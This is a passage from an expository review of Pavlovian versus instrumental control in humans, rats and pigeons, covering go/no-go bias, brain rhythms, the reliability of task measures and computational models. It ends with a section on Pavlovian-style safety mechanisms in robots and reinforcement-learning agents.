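Threatened losses also affect planning. Participants in Huys and colleagues' study pruned their plans at large losses, meaning they stopped evaluating a route when they reached one. Suppose one route loses 70 points and then gains 140, and another loses 20 and then gains 20. The first is better by 70 points, but someone who stops at the loss of 70 will choose the second. In the go/no-go task, the urge to hold back competes with a correct action value the person has already learned, whereas someone who prunes never works out the better route's value and so can't tell from their own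 estimates that they are making a mistake.

### A brain rhythm that rises with conflict

Electrodes over the middle of the forehead and the area behind it pick up a rhythm of four to eight cycles a second, called midfrontal theta. It gets stronger in many tasks that require people to resist a tempting wrong response. In the 2018 experiment by Swart and colleagues, theta on correct trials was stronger for the conflict cues than for the others between 450 and 650 milliseconds after the cue appeared. The average press came at 753 milliseconds, so the rhythm rose early enough to influence the choice.

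When Swart and colleagues then added theta to their model, the model improved most if stronger theta reduced the Pavlovian response bias, and less if it changed the learning bias or strengthened the action values. The response bias was also smaller when midfrontal theta was synchronized with activity in motor and lateral prefrontal areas. This suggests that the midfrontal area detects the conflict and other areas help to restrain the response. But the experiment recorded theta without changing it, so theta could accompany successful restraint without causing it.

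A 2026 study, *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, used a similar task with people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and linked their difficulties to weaker coordination between midfrontal and motor areas.

A drug that affects dopamine can also change the bias, though not in the same direction for everyone. In a 2017 study by Swart and colleagues, participants did the task once after a placebo and once after methylphenidate, which slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline from the gaps between brain cells. The drug had no reliable effect on the average bias, but it increased the bias in people who could hold more in working memory and reduced it in people who could hold less, mainly by changing how often they pressed the wrong button for win cues.

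### Does losing control strengthen the bias?

Dorfman and Gershman's rule gives Pavlovian control more weight when reward seems uncontrollable, because there is nothing to gain from learning which action is best if actions don't affect the outcome. The rule therefore predicts a stronger Pavlovian bias when people have less control. To test this, they gave people one cue that required pressing to win, one that required withholding to win, and a third that set the level of control. The third cue brought a reward on half of the trials in the low-control condition, while pressing for it brought a reward on 80 per cent of trials in the high-control condition.

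The measure of bias was accuracy in pressing to win minus accuracy in withholding to win. It was larger in the low-control condition, both among 185 people who each had one level of control and among 129 who had both. The effects were small, about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, and each only just reached statistical significance. Dorfman and Gershman had also excluded anyone who scored below 30 per cent with any cue. That rule would remove the people with the strongest bias, who almost always pressed when they should have withheld.

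Because the task had no losses, the measure can't separate the Pavlovian bias from a general readiness to press. Dorfman and Gershman reply that pressing was rewarded more often in the high-control condition, so a general readiness to press should have been stronger there, but they found the opposite. Predictability is another problem, because a cue followed by reward half the time is less predictable than one followed by reward 80 per cent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues say future work should separate controllability from predictability, which their own measure doesn't do. The simulations in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* suggest a cleaner comparison. With one cue, shock was equally likely whatever the simulated agent did. With the other, the best action led to the same chance of shock, but every other action made shock certain. The agent relied more on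 Pavlovian control with the first cue.

In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) applied the rule to two older experiments, including the 2012 brain-scanning study. A model that varied the Pavlovian weight from trial to trial fitted people's choices better than models with a fixed weight. When the model gave Pavlovian control a high weight, people had a stronger preference for pressing in response to win cues, but their preference hardly changed for cues that threatened a loss.

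Gershman and colleagues suggest this is because most people begin by expecting good things from any cue. Even a cue for losses would then encourage pressing early in the task, when the Pavlovian weight is high, and inhibit it only later. In the 2012 data, people did favour pressing for such cues in the first 40 trials and withholding in the last 40. Midfrontal theta was also weaker when the model's Pavlovian weight was high, which fits the idea that theta accompanies restraint. However, neither experiment varied controllability, so the evidence depends on the model's estimates of how much control people believed they had.

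Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues (2023), in *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*, tested whether losing control over outcomes strengthens the Pavlovian bias. Participants did three rounds of a go/no-go task, with new cards each time and random outcomes in the second round. The researchers expected people to fall back on Pavlovian responses in that round, but in the 57 participants they analysed, the bias fell and remained lower afterwards.

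A weak electric current through the scalp, aimed at the medial prefrontal cortex, counteracted the fall in the bias. Sedlinská and colleagues had expected the current to reduce the bias, as it had in an earlier experiment when people had less control. The current didn't change theta, but they couldn't analyse theta during the stimulation itself because of interference from the current.

Every participant lost control in the second round, so the experiment can't show how the bias would have changed if control had continued. Practice may have reduced the bias. Sedlinská and colleagues also suggest that the bias depends on how much control people think they have, which may differ from how much the experimenter gives them. Loss of control may strengthen the bias under some conditions, but its effect in people is too small and inconsistent to explain much of the variation between them.

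### Larger rewards and sooner rewards

If the learned value of a cue drives the Pavlovian response, raising the stakes should strengthen it. But higher stakes also give people more reason to override it. Algermissen and den Ouden, in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, tested these predictions against each other with 55 people. On half the trials, a red circle around the cue meant the points at stake were multiplied by five.

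Neither prediction held. The higher stakes slowed people down, especially with the conflict cues, but did not make them more or less accurate. The estimates rule out a change larger than roughly 15 per cent of the bias. The two effects may have cancelled each other out, or people may have tried harder to control themselves without success. Algermissen and den Ouden also mention that in rodents, a large, imminent reward can suppress the actions aimed at getting it.

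A simpler possibility is that the response depends on whether a cue signals a gain or a loss, and hardly at all on the size of either. Swart and colleagues already model it this way, giving every win cue one fixed value and every loss cue the opposite value. If this possibility is right, the v in the equation describes the human bias poorly, though it works well enough when all the stakes are equal.

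The Pavlovian pull seems to be stronger when the reward is immediate. In *Pavlovian impatience*, 184 people did a go/no-go task for two rewards that each person had valued equally in earlier choices. One was €28 in 120 days, and the other was a smaller amount on the same day, averaging about €13. Two cues led to the immediate reward and two to the delayed one. Participants pressed on 60 per cent of trials when the immediate reward was available and on 52 per cent when the delayed one was.

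The tendency to press more for the immediate reward was clearest when people should have withheld a press, and in that situation it was stronger in those who had been more impatient in the earlier choices. But the effect was small on average and varied widely, and some participants pressed more for the delayed reward. Across the group, people also did not press reliably faster for the immediate reward, as a stronger urge might have made them do. The result poses a problem for the idea of a single value, because two rewards that people valued equally when choosing between them had different effects on pressing.

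### Does practice reduce the bias?

In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues had 103 people play a game version of the task, deciding whether to repair robots on a conveyor belt. The players played again 3, 14 and 28 days later. They got 85 per cent of trials right on the first day and nearly all from the second session on, and their Pavlovian bias fell by half or more.

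This probably doesn't mean the Pavlovian pull itself weakened. The robots came in groups of four, one of each type, so a player who had worked out which winning robot needed a press also knew that the other one didn't. Several players' comments suggested they had reasoned this way.

In a second experiment, Zorowitz and colleagues removed the shortcut. A new group of 110 people saw 24 robots for only 8 to 12 trials each, and the robot types no longer came in complete sets. The bias was larger than in the first experiment and fell only slightly after the first session. Knowing how a task works can evidently reduce Pavlovian errors, but much less so when people have to learn each new cue from its outcomes.

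Researchers have also designed training to reduce the bias. In an online experiment with 690 people, half practised with conflict cues for five sessions and the other half practised without conflict. Accuracy in the conflict group rose from 69 to 86 per cent, but accuracy alone can't show whether the urge weakened, restraint improved or people learned the answers faster. The benefits also didn't seem to extend beyond the task, since depression, anxiety and willingness to gamble changed no more in the conflict group than in the other group.

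### Can the task say anything about one person?

A bias can be easy to find in a group but hard to measure in an individual. If nearly everyone has a similar bias, chance errors will largely determine who scores highest on a given day. Researchers check for this problem with test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and about 0 if the first score doesn't predict the second. By convention, 0.7 or higher is acceptable.

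Earlier estimates of the Pavlovian parameter from the go/no-go task had poor test-retest reliability. Zorowitz and colleagues cite one study in which the correlation between sessions was 0.10 over 6 to 18 months, and another in which it was 0.25 over two weeks. Their own experiments estimated approach and avoidance separately.

| Version of the task | Approach bias | Avoidance bias |
|---|---|---|
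| Standard task, played as a game | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Redesigned task with 24 robots | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Part of the improvement over the older studies comes from how Zorowitz and colleagues estimated everyone's parameters together, which reduces the effect of chance errors on each person's score. They also excluded about 30 per cent of the people they recruited, mostly for careless answers or for failing to learn even to press for a win. The redesigned task may be less reliable with patients or children, since healthy adults already found it more demanding than the standard one.

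Low reliability hides real relationships between the bias and anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the bias has a true correlation of 0.3 with anxiety, and a questionnaire measures anxiety perfectly. Studies would find an average correlation of about 0.09 if the reliability of the bias measure is 0.10, about 0.19 if it is 0.40, and 0.25 if it is 0.70. Detecting the relationship would take roughly seven times as many people at the lowest reliability as at the highest. Small studies with an unreliable measure will miss most real relationships, and the relationships they report are more likely to be exaggerated or due to chance.

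Older clinical findings on Pavlovian bias warrant caution. Zorowitz and colleagues list reports of a stronger bias in people with a first episode of psychosis or a history of trauma, and of a weaker one in people with depression or schizophrenia. Psychosis is a central feature of schizophrenia, so it is odd that the bias would be stronger in one group and weaker in the other. The illness may change over time, or the studies may have measured different things, but chance is also a plausible explanation. Comparing the averages of large groups is safer than using one session of the standard task to decide whether a particular patient has a strong bias.

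Even a reliable score may be a poor predictor of how someone behaves outside the task. The 690 people in the training experiment also chose between safe amounts and gambles, and researchers have interpreted two parameters of the gambling task as Pavlovian approach and avoidance. These parameters had correlations of 0.02 and 0.04 with approach and avoidance in the go/no-go task.

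## Do the two controllers really use the same value?

Immediate and delayed payments affect button pressing differently, which already counts against a single value behind both choice and reflex. Experimenters can test this more directly in rats, by changing what a reward is worth to a rat, or blocking its dopamine, and seeing which responses change. The results have different implications for the three meanings of "one value": that both controllers learn from the same reward signal, that they use the same stored number, and that they have the same goals.

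### Working to switch on a cue

In conditioned reinforcement, an animal learns to press a lever just to switch on a light that used to precede food. Dayan and colleagues treat this as a sign that both controllers attach value to the same things.

A standard design in reinforcement learning, the actor-critic, shows how one number could both reward the pressing and attract the animal to the light. One part, the critic, stores a value v for each situation. The other part, the actor, stores how strongly the animal tends towards each action. After every action, a prediction error updates both:

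prediction error = r + γ·v(after) − v(before)

Here γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the light has a v of 0.8 from its earlier pairings with food, the dark chamber has a v of 0, and γ is 0.9. Pressing the lever brings no food, so r is 0, but the error is still 0.72, which makes the animal more likely to press again. The same 0.8 could also determine how strongly the light attracts the animal. When the light goes off without food, a negative error lowers its value, so pressing and approach should both eventually fade.

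Conditioned reinforcement doesn't prove that the two controllers share one value, though, because two separate stores that had learned from the same food would both give the light a high value. It would be stronger evidence if the animals most attracted to a cue also worked hardest to see it.

### Rats that go to the cue and rats that go to the food

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared two lines of rats bred for 20 generations for high or low activity in unfamiliar surroundings. A lever slid into the chamber for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray somewhere else. The active line became sign-trackers, which go to the lever and handle it. The other line became goal-trackers, which go to the tray while the lever is out. Both lines learned their response at the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food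 equally well for both.

The rats could then poke their noses into two ports, one of which made the lever appear briefly without food. Both lines poked that port more than the other, and more than control rats that had received the lever and food at unrelated times did. The difference from the controls was larger in sign-trackers, so the rats that approached the lever most also worked hardest for it, as expected if both controllers use the same value.

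But the goal-trackers also worked for a lever that they seldom approached. A cue can therefore reward an action without attracting the animal. In the 2006 model, v would be the same for both lines, because the same food followed the same lever. The difference would have to come from the Pavlovian weight or from different built-in responses in the two lines.

The dopamine recordings differed too. Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine over six days in the core of the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine from the midbrain. In sign-trackers, release grew at the lever and shrank at the food, as expected if dopamine carries a prediction error. In goal-trackers, neither response changed much, although these rats had also learned that food was coming. Eleven ordinary rats (six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers) showed the same two patterns.

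In another experiment, rats from both lines had seven training sessions under flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. While the drug was active, it reduced approach to both the lever and the tray. In an eighth session, without the drug, the sign-tracking line still didn't approach the lever, but the goal-tracking line went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug. Flagel and colleagues concluded that rats need dopamine to learn to approach the cue but not to learn to approach the food site.

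A later experiment weakens this conclusion. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking. Blocking D2 dopamine receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking, but blocking D1 receptors impaired the learning of both. Neither study cleanly compares Pavlovian with instrumental learning, because waiting at the tray gets a rat to its food sooner, so the rat could have learned to wait there in either way.

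### A cue for disgusting salt

If Pavlovian approach depends on a stored v, it should change only when new experience changes v. Robinson and Berridge (*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, 2013) tested this with 12 rats and a salt solution three times as strong as seawater. Rats won't normally drink it, so a tube delivered it into their mouths. A lever and a sound preceded each squirt. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, preceded sugar water. Nothing followed a third lever.

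The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together make the body respond as if it were short of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, without either solution.

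The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers reacted to the salt lever in the same way. Several days later, when the rats had recovered their normal salt balance, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

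The learning rule in the 2006 model can't produce this, because v can become positive only after squirts that taste good, and the rats changed their behaviour without receiving any. Suppose v for the salt lever had reached −1 and the learning rate is 0.2. If the salt now tasted good, with a reward of 1, v would rise to −0.6 after one squirt, −0.28 after two and −0.02 after three, and would become positive only after the fourth.

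One reservation is that the sugar lever may have taught the rats that levers can be attractive. Robinson and Berridge accept that this could have helped, but it doesn't explain why the attraction spread to the salt lever and not to the third one.

Instrumental control seems to adjust more slowly. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats failed to work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. A rat could therefore approach a cue for salt while its instrumental actions still reflected the old, unpleasant value. In other experiments they cite, salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever more if it had been paired with salt. But the lever was also a cue for salt, so the extra pressing could have been Pavlovian.

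### How a cue can gain value without new learning

Dayan, who helped write the 2006 model, and Berridge took up the salt result in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). They argue that an animal can work out a Pavlovian value when it meets the cue, using its knowledge of which outcome the cue predicts. The lever brings saltiness to mind, saltiness is good because the body now needs salt, and so the lever becomes attractive. A learned value alone can't support this calculation, because −1 records that something bad followed the lever but not that it was salty.

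An earlier model shows why the kind of outcome matters. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, adjust a cue's learned value by a factor κ that represents the state of the body. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever, the adjustment is roughly

present value = learned value + log κ

In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the salt lever keeps its value of −1. If salt deprivation raises κ to 7.4, the logarithm is about 2 and the lever's value becomes about 1. But the same adjustment would raise the third lever's value from 0 to about 2, and the rats ignored that lever. The equation works only if κ applies to the salt lever alone, and it doesn't explain how the brain would select that lever.

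*Reward Bases* (2024) offers a simpler solution, in which the animal stores a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights each one by the animal's current need for that reward. In the invented example below, sugar always has a weight of 1, while salt's weight changes from −1 to 1.

| Lever | Salt expected | Sugar expected | Value in the normal state | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
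| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the salt lever changes, as in the experiment, and the animal doesn't need to taste the salt again or plan. Dayan and Berridge would still call this a simple kind of model, because they consider predicting which outcome will follow to be the most basic form of model. They also mention that rats without a neocortex can adjust what they have learned about salt when they become short of it, so the calculation can't be very sophisticated. They acknowledge that nobody had yet worked out a full algorithm for it.

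Dopamine signals can also change without new learning. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) made a food less valuable to rats by letting them eat before a test. The cue for that food then triggered less dopamine release, although the rats had not experienced the cue and the devalued food together.

However, some Pavlovian responses don't adjust. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) found that after sugar water had lost its value, rats kept approaching the cue for it but went to the food site less. None of the rats was a pure sign-tracker, so the difference between the responses can't simply be a difference between two kinds of rat. The finding isn't secure. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) lists three studies that found sign-trackers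 less sensitive to devaluation and a fourth, by Derman and colleagues, that disputes this.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training, an animal's prediction may become less specific. A cue that once predicted watermelon might come to predict only something juicy and pleasant. If the animal then learns that watermelon makes it ill, this vaguer prediction does not change, and the cue still attracts the animal. Hunger or a shortage of salt may act on the value of cues more directly than a learned aversion does, which would explain why the response to the salt lever changed so quickly.

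Dayan and Berridge recognise that this suggestion makes the theory harder to test, because a vague prediction behaves much like a stored value. They propose looking for effects of outside information. Someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may lose interest in its smell there, but a stored value couldn't change just because of something the person read.

We don't yet know whether instrumental control uses the same calculation. Dayan and Berridge give some reasons to think it doesn't. Rats with blocked dopamine receptors can still learn a food's new value by tasting it in a new state, and then adjust how hard they work for it. By contrast, blocking these receptors weakens the power of a Pavlovian cue, and boosting dopamine strengthens it. But Dayan and Berridge also describe an alternative in which instrumental planning has access to the new value, but the estimate is so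 uncertain that old habits keep control until the animal has tasted the food.

### Planning over situations and valuing objects

Lesaint and colleagues' model of the pigeon experiments combines a planning system with a separate system that assigns values to objects. The planning system learns which situation follows each action and where food appears, then uses this knowledge to predict outcomes and calculate how far each action falls short of the best one. The other system can't predict the effects of an action. It uses a prediction error to update an object's value when the simulated pigeon acts towards that object.

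The model adds the results of the two systems, using a mixing weight, w, for the value of objects. For a trained bird standing at the key, let food be worth 1 and ignore the short delay before it arrives. Holding back is the best action, so its score is zero. Pecking falls short of it by 1 but gains a bonus from the key:

score(peck) = −(1 − w) + w·v(key)

If the key has a value of 0.5, pecking scores −0.7 for the restrained pigeons (w = 0.2) and 0.35 for the persistent ones (w = 0.9). Pecking scores higher than holding back whenever the key's value is above (1 − w)/w, the same threshold as in the 2006 model. For the persistent birds the threshold is 0.11, and in the simulation they keep going back to the key. For the restrained birds it is 4. A cue for food worth 1 can't reach that value, so they stop pecking, apart from some exploration.

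Lesaint and colleagues first developed the model for rats in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014), partly to explain the dopamine recordings of Flagel and colleagues. The rat model also assumes that objects lose value by staying present between trials. The food tray loses value because it is always there, while the lever disappears between trials and keeps its value. A rat that attends to the tray would therefore find the food partly surprising every time, which could explain why goal-trackers' dopamine response to food persists. In the version for pigeons, Lesaint and colleagues predict that closing off the feeder between trials would make it more attractive and reduce pecking at a key that cancels food.

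Results from other species also fit the idea of a mixture, but only loosely. Lesaint and colleagues cite a study in which guinea pigs, on average, approached the cue during autoshaping but switched to the food site under an omission schedule. In another study, only one of four squirrel monkeys kept touching a key when touching it cancelled the food, and only in early sessions. The monkeys still turned towards the key and sometimes approached it.

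The model's success with pigeons doesn't show that pigeons plan. Lesaint and colleagues point out that a simpler system with learned action values would have given similar results, because both systems end up with the same values. They need the planning system to model the rats, since it can keep learning when a drug blocks the dopamine signal that updates the value of objects.

### Can a single system do it all?

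Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, avoid the mixing weight. Their simulated rat looks a few steps ahead, predicts what each sequence of actions will bring, and adds a learned value for everything beyond that point:

action value = predicted reward over three steps + 0.73 × learned value of the situation reached

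The factor 0.73 is a discount of 0.9 applied three times. Each step is one second, and three steps are just enough to press a lever, go to the food site and eat.

Habits arise because the two parts learn at different speeds. The rat quickly learns what follows each action, so early in training its choices depend mostly on the predictions, while the learned value builds up over many sessions. When Okitsu and Sakai change the worth of the food from 1 to −1, the predicted reward changes at once but the learned value doesn't. The more training a rat has had, the less this change reduces its pressing, which is the usual sign of a habit.

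The model also produces specific PIT. The rat adds the food it expects from the cue to the food it expects from pressing. When both predict pellets, pressing becomes more attractive. When one predicts pellets and the other sugar water, the rat gains less from the combination because it can consume only one outcome at a time. The effect disappears if the rat can't look far enough ahead to foresee the food.

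Cues also make the simulated rat go to the food site more, because it can eat sooner if it is there when food arrives. Food eaten one step sooner is worth 1 instead of 0.9. This behavior depends on its consequences, so it is under instrumental control even though the procedure is Pavlovian. The simulated cues have no location, so the rat can't approach the cue itself the way sign-trackers and pigeons do.

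A cue can also reduce lever pressing in the model. After more sessions with the cue and fewer with the lever, the cue draws the rat to the food site, and the rat presses less. This resembles a Pavlovian response interfering with an instrumental one, but going to the site was a reasonable choice given what the rat had learned, because the cue had signalled free food there in training. The rat would lose food by going there if only pressing produced food, but pressing earned nothing in the simulated test.

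Okitsu and Sakai did not simulate an omission schedule. Their equations let the rat learn a separate prediction for each action, so it should learn that a certain response cancels the food and then avoid that response, except for occasional random choices. The model adds no bonus for approaching a reward cue when the predicted consequences favor staying away. The closest behavior it produces is a well-trained rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, but that is an outdated habit. The model can explain several effects that researchers often attribute to separate controllers, but so far it doesn't explain why an animal keeps responding to a reward cue when the response loses it the reward.

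The simulated rat also separately stores predictions of what will follow, the worth of each outcome and the long-run value of situations. Devaluation immediately changes only one of these.

### Same signal, same number, same goals

The idea that both controllers learn from the same reward signal has reasonable support. In *PVLV* (2007), O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues describe a common view that the same burst of dopamine at the time of reward trains both. Their own model shows that the controllers could share a training signal without sharing a store of learned values. One part of the model learns to expect the reward itself and another learns the value of cues. Together they produce a dopamine signal that can also train actions. A shared signal is most plausible for cue approach and habits. It is less certain for goal-tracking, because the drug results conflict, and planning may depend mainly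 on learning which event follows which.

A single stored number can't account for the evidence. The salt lever became attractive before any new experience could have updated such a number, and specific PIT requires the animal to know which food is coming. Goal-trackers also worked to see a lever that hardly attracted them. But the explanation of the pigeons' conflict works equally well if the value of the key is stored separately from the values of the two actions.

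The claim that the two controllers have the same goals holds best when the animal's needs stay the same. A hungry pigeon on an omission schedule wants grain throughout, so Dayan and colleagues can explain its pecking without a second goal. The goals can diverge when the worth of an outcome changes, because one controller may adjust before the other. The salt-deprived rats seem to be an example, if instrumental control really can't adjust until they taste the salt. The explanation of the pigeon's pecking therefore doesn't automatically extend to an animal that still approaches a cue for food it no longer wants.

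## What are fixed responses to predicted reward good for?

Approaching a sign of food usually brings an animal closer to food, and avoiding a sign of danger usually keeps it safe. A pigeon on an omission schedule is an exception, because the experimenter has arranged for pecking to cancel the grain. A built-in response works on the first trial because the animal doesn't have to discover it. Even if the response is sometimes wrong, it can be worth having when learning is slow or mistakes can kill, provided the world still resembles the one in which it evolved.

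### A fixed rule against a learner

Suppose an animal repeatedly has to choose between two actions, only one of which is right. A fixed rule, such as "approach the cue", picks the right action from the first trial in 90 per cent of the settings the animal might be born into. A learner without the rule has to guess at first, so it is right half the time. Its accuracy then rises linearly to 99 per cent at trial 40 and stays there.

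| Trials so far | Correct responses, fixed rule | Correct responses, learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 36 | 29.8 |
| 109 | 98.10 | 98.11 |
| 200 | 180 | 188.2 |

The learner becomes more accurate than the rule at trial 33, but its early mistakes still leave it 6.2 correct responses behind after 40 trials. It then gains 0.09 correct responses per trial on the rule, so it needs another 69 trials to catch up, which it does at trial 109. An animal that meets the situation fewer times than that will do better, on average, with the rule.

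The average combines settings with very different results. The rule is always right in nine settings out of ten, and the learner never catches up in those because it still makes a mistake on one trial in a hundred. In the tenth setting, which is the kind a pigeon faces under an omission schedule, the rule is always wrong and the learner is ahead from the start.

The rule looks better still if mistakes can be fatal. If each wrong choice carried a 2 per cent risk of death, about 18.5 per cent of learners would die within 40 trials, compared with 5.5 per cent of animals that follow the rule. All the deaths among rule-followers would occur in the one setting where the rule is wrong, and more than half of the rule-followers there would die.

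An animal that follows the rule for 32 trials takes the same action each time and finds out little about the other one. It may therefore have learned too little by trial 33 to benefit from switching to what it has learned, even though switching then would seem to be the best plan.

### What an animal can know at birth

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review how animals and machines can learn without coming to serious harm. They distinguish two approaches. One changes what the learner is trying to achieve, for example by making it concentrate on the worst possible outcomes. The other keeps the original aim but changes how the learner behaves while it is still learning about the world. They place Pavlovian responses in the second group, as a rough solution to the right problem. A built-in tendency to withdraw has the advantage of needing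 only a prediction of harm, whereas a learner that concentrates on the worst outcomes may have to keep track of the whole range of possible results.

Animals can also start life with expectations. Many are wary of anything unfamiliar. Mahajan and Seymour interpret this as a pessimistic starting value, meaning that the animal treats a new object as bad until experience shows otherwise. This protects an animal the first time it meets a danger, before it has had a chance to learn. Watching another animal get hurt can provide the same protection. But an inherited expectation may spread to harmless things, or persist after the surroundings have become safer.

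### Robots that react to a prediction

If a robot backs away only after it collides with something, the collision has already strained its motors. In 2014, Modayil and Sutton showed how a robot with limited sensors could avoid this by learning to predict collisions. The prediction triggered an evasive movement fixed in advance, so the robot could move away before the impact.

*The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes a general method in which a machine learns to predict an event but does not learn its response. The machine responds either when the event happens or when its prediction rises above a threshold, and it does not check whether the response earns any reward.

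The right threshold depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the prediction is 1 at the moment of contact and is multiplied by 0.9 for each step before it. If the robot needs three steps to get out of the way, the threshold can be no higher than 0.9³, or about 0.73. A threshold of 0.3 would make the robot react eleven steps ahead, but it would also make the robot react more often when no collision was coming, especially if its predictions are inaccurate.

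*Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) describes a later use of the method on a robot arm. When the predicted chance of contact was high enough, the system sent a fixed signal to the person or automatic controller steering the arm. The system learned its predictions during use, with no training beforehand.

Successful avoidance makes this kind of learning harder. Each time the arm stops short, the predicted contact doesn't happen, so an ordinary learning rule lowers the prediction until the arm may hit the same object again. The waves in the pigeons' pecking may have come from similar feedback. The researchers compared several learning methods partly by whether the arm kept avoiding contact when it repeated its movements.

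Both robots were meant to avoid contact, so the fixed response was the right one. An equivalent of the omission schedule would require the arm to press a button or pick up a cup, and would test whether the prediction of contact hindered the arm.

### A fear signal that makes exploration safer

Learning programs often combine reward and punishment in a single score, so a later gain can cancel out an earlier injury. This works better for a game than for an animal or a robot, which may not survive long enough to collect the gain. Mahajan and colleagues therefore gave their simulated agents a separate memory for pain. If a corridor causes pain of 0.5 and leads to a reward of 1, the combined score is 0.5, ignoring the delay. The pain memory still holds 0.5, however large the reward is, and adds to the agent's tendency to withdraw.

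In their main simulation, agents had to cross a maze with painful squares to reach a reward, and one move in ten went sideways by accident. The researchers ran each kind of agent for 1,000 attempts, measuring safety by the total pain it suffered and efficiency by the total steps it took. With the Pavlovian weight, ω, fixed at 0.5, agents suffered less pain than purely instrumental ones but took more steps. With ω at 0.9, they did badly on both measures because they avoided painful squares so strongly that they had trouble finding the reward, and an attempt ended only when they found it.

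A flexible weight worked better. In this maze, the rule was:

ω = 6.5 × average size of recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1

An average error of about 0.15 is enough to give the Pavlovian response full control. As the agents learned the maze, their errors shrank and ω settled at about 0.42. It stayed well above zero because the accidental sideways moves kept causing errors. These agents were almost as safe as those with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

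The comparison somewhat favors the flexible weight, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for a suitable multiplier for each maze but, in this one, compared it with only three fixed weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). A well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer. They claim only that some settings of the flexible rule ease the trade-off.

The withdrawal response was also unusually well suited to its surroundings. The researchers determined which movements should count as withdrawal by first training agents in the same maze with the punishments but no reward. It was as if the agents had evolved in the maze where they were tested, so their built-in response could not be out of date.

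The pain memory, however, began empty, and so did the record of recent errors that sets ω. An agent therefore had no fear of a painful square until it had been hurt. The design can limit repeated injuries but would not prevent a fatal first one. To avoid that, the agent would need something like an animal's wariness of new things.

Mahajan and colleagues tested their agents where withdrawal was the wrong response, in the maze whose larger reward lay behind painful squares. A stronger bias made the agents settle for the smaller reward. After accounting for pain and delay, the larger reward was only slightly better, and purely instrumental agents went to each side about equally often. The maze therefore shows how the bias reduces reward, but it is not a severe test. The researchers used only fixed weights there, so it is unclear whether the flexible weight would have fallen early enough for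 agents to discover the larger reward.

A third maze had three routes, and the longest was free of pain. Raising the fixed weight to about 0.7 made the agents safer. Above that, they could take more steps and also experience more pain, because they spent so long searching the painless squares that accidental moves kept carrying them into painful ones.

The simulations don't show that an agent needs a separate Pavlovian system to be safe. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a purely instrumental learner might behave similarly if it gave more weight to punishment. They prefer a separate fear system partly because researchers know much more about its basis in the brain.

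They also looked for the flexible weight in 28 people who met coloured jellyfish in virtual reality. Participants had to either touch each jellyfish or pull their hand back, and the wrong choice usually brought a painful shock. For two of the four colours, withdrawal was eventually the wrong response. Participants received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with about 120 expected from random choices and about 66 from perfect ones.

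Simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no reliable Pavlovian bias, but a model with a flexible weight fitted the data better than one with a fixed weight. For two of the colours, participants could not control the shocks in the first half but could in the second. Uncertainty therefore only fell during the experiment, so anything else that changed with practice could have produced the same decline in the weight. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain as the task went on.

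Separate learning about punishment has also been useful in a physical robot. Mahajan and Seymour describe experiments in which a small wheeled robot navigated mazes with a camera and a laser scanner. Learning to avoid pain early on helped it reach its goals later. The robot's design builds on a method that learns separate action values for reward and punishment. However, this method is closer to a pair of instrumental learners than to a Pavlovian response, because the robot has to learn which movements avoid harm.

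### Agents drawn to gates

A more recent design gives agents built-in responses to good signs as well as bad ones. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents, which could represent drones, searching a building for a radio beacon. The building was a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre squares. Each agent could hover or move one square in any of four directions, and a mission ended when the group could locate the beacon to within half a metre.

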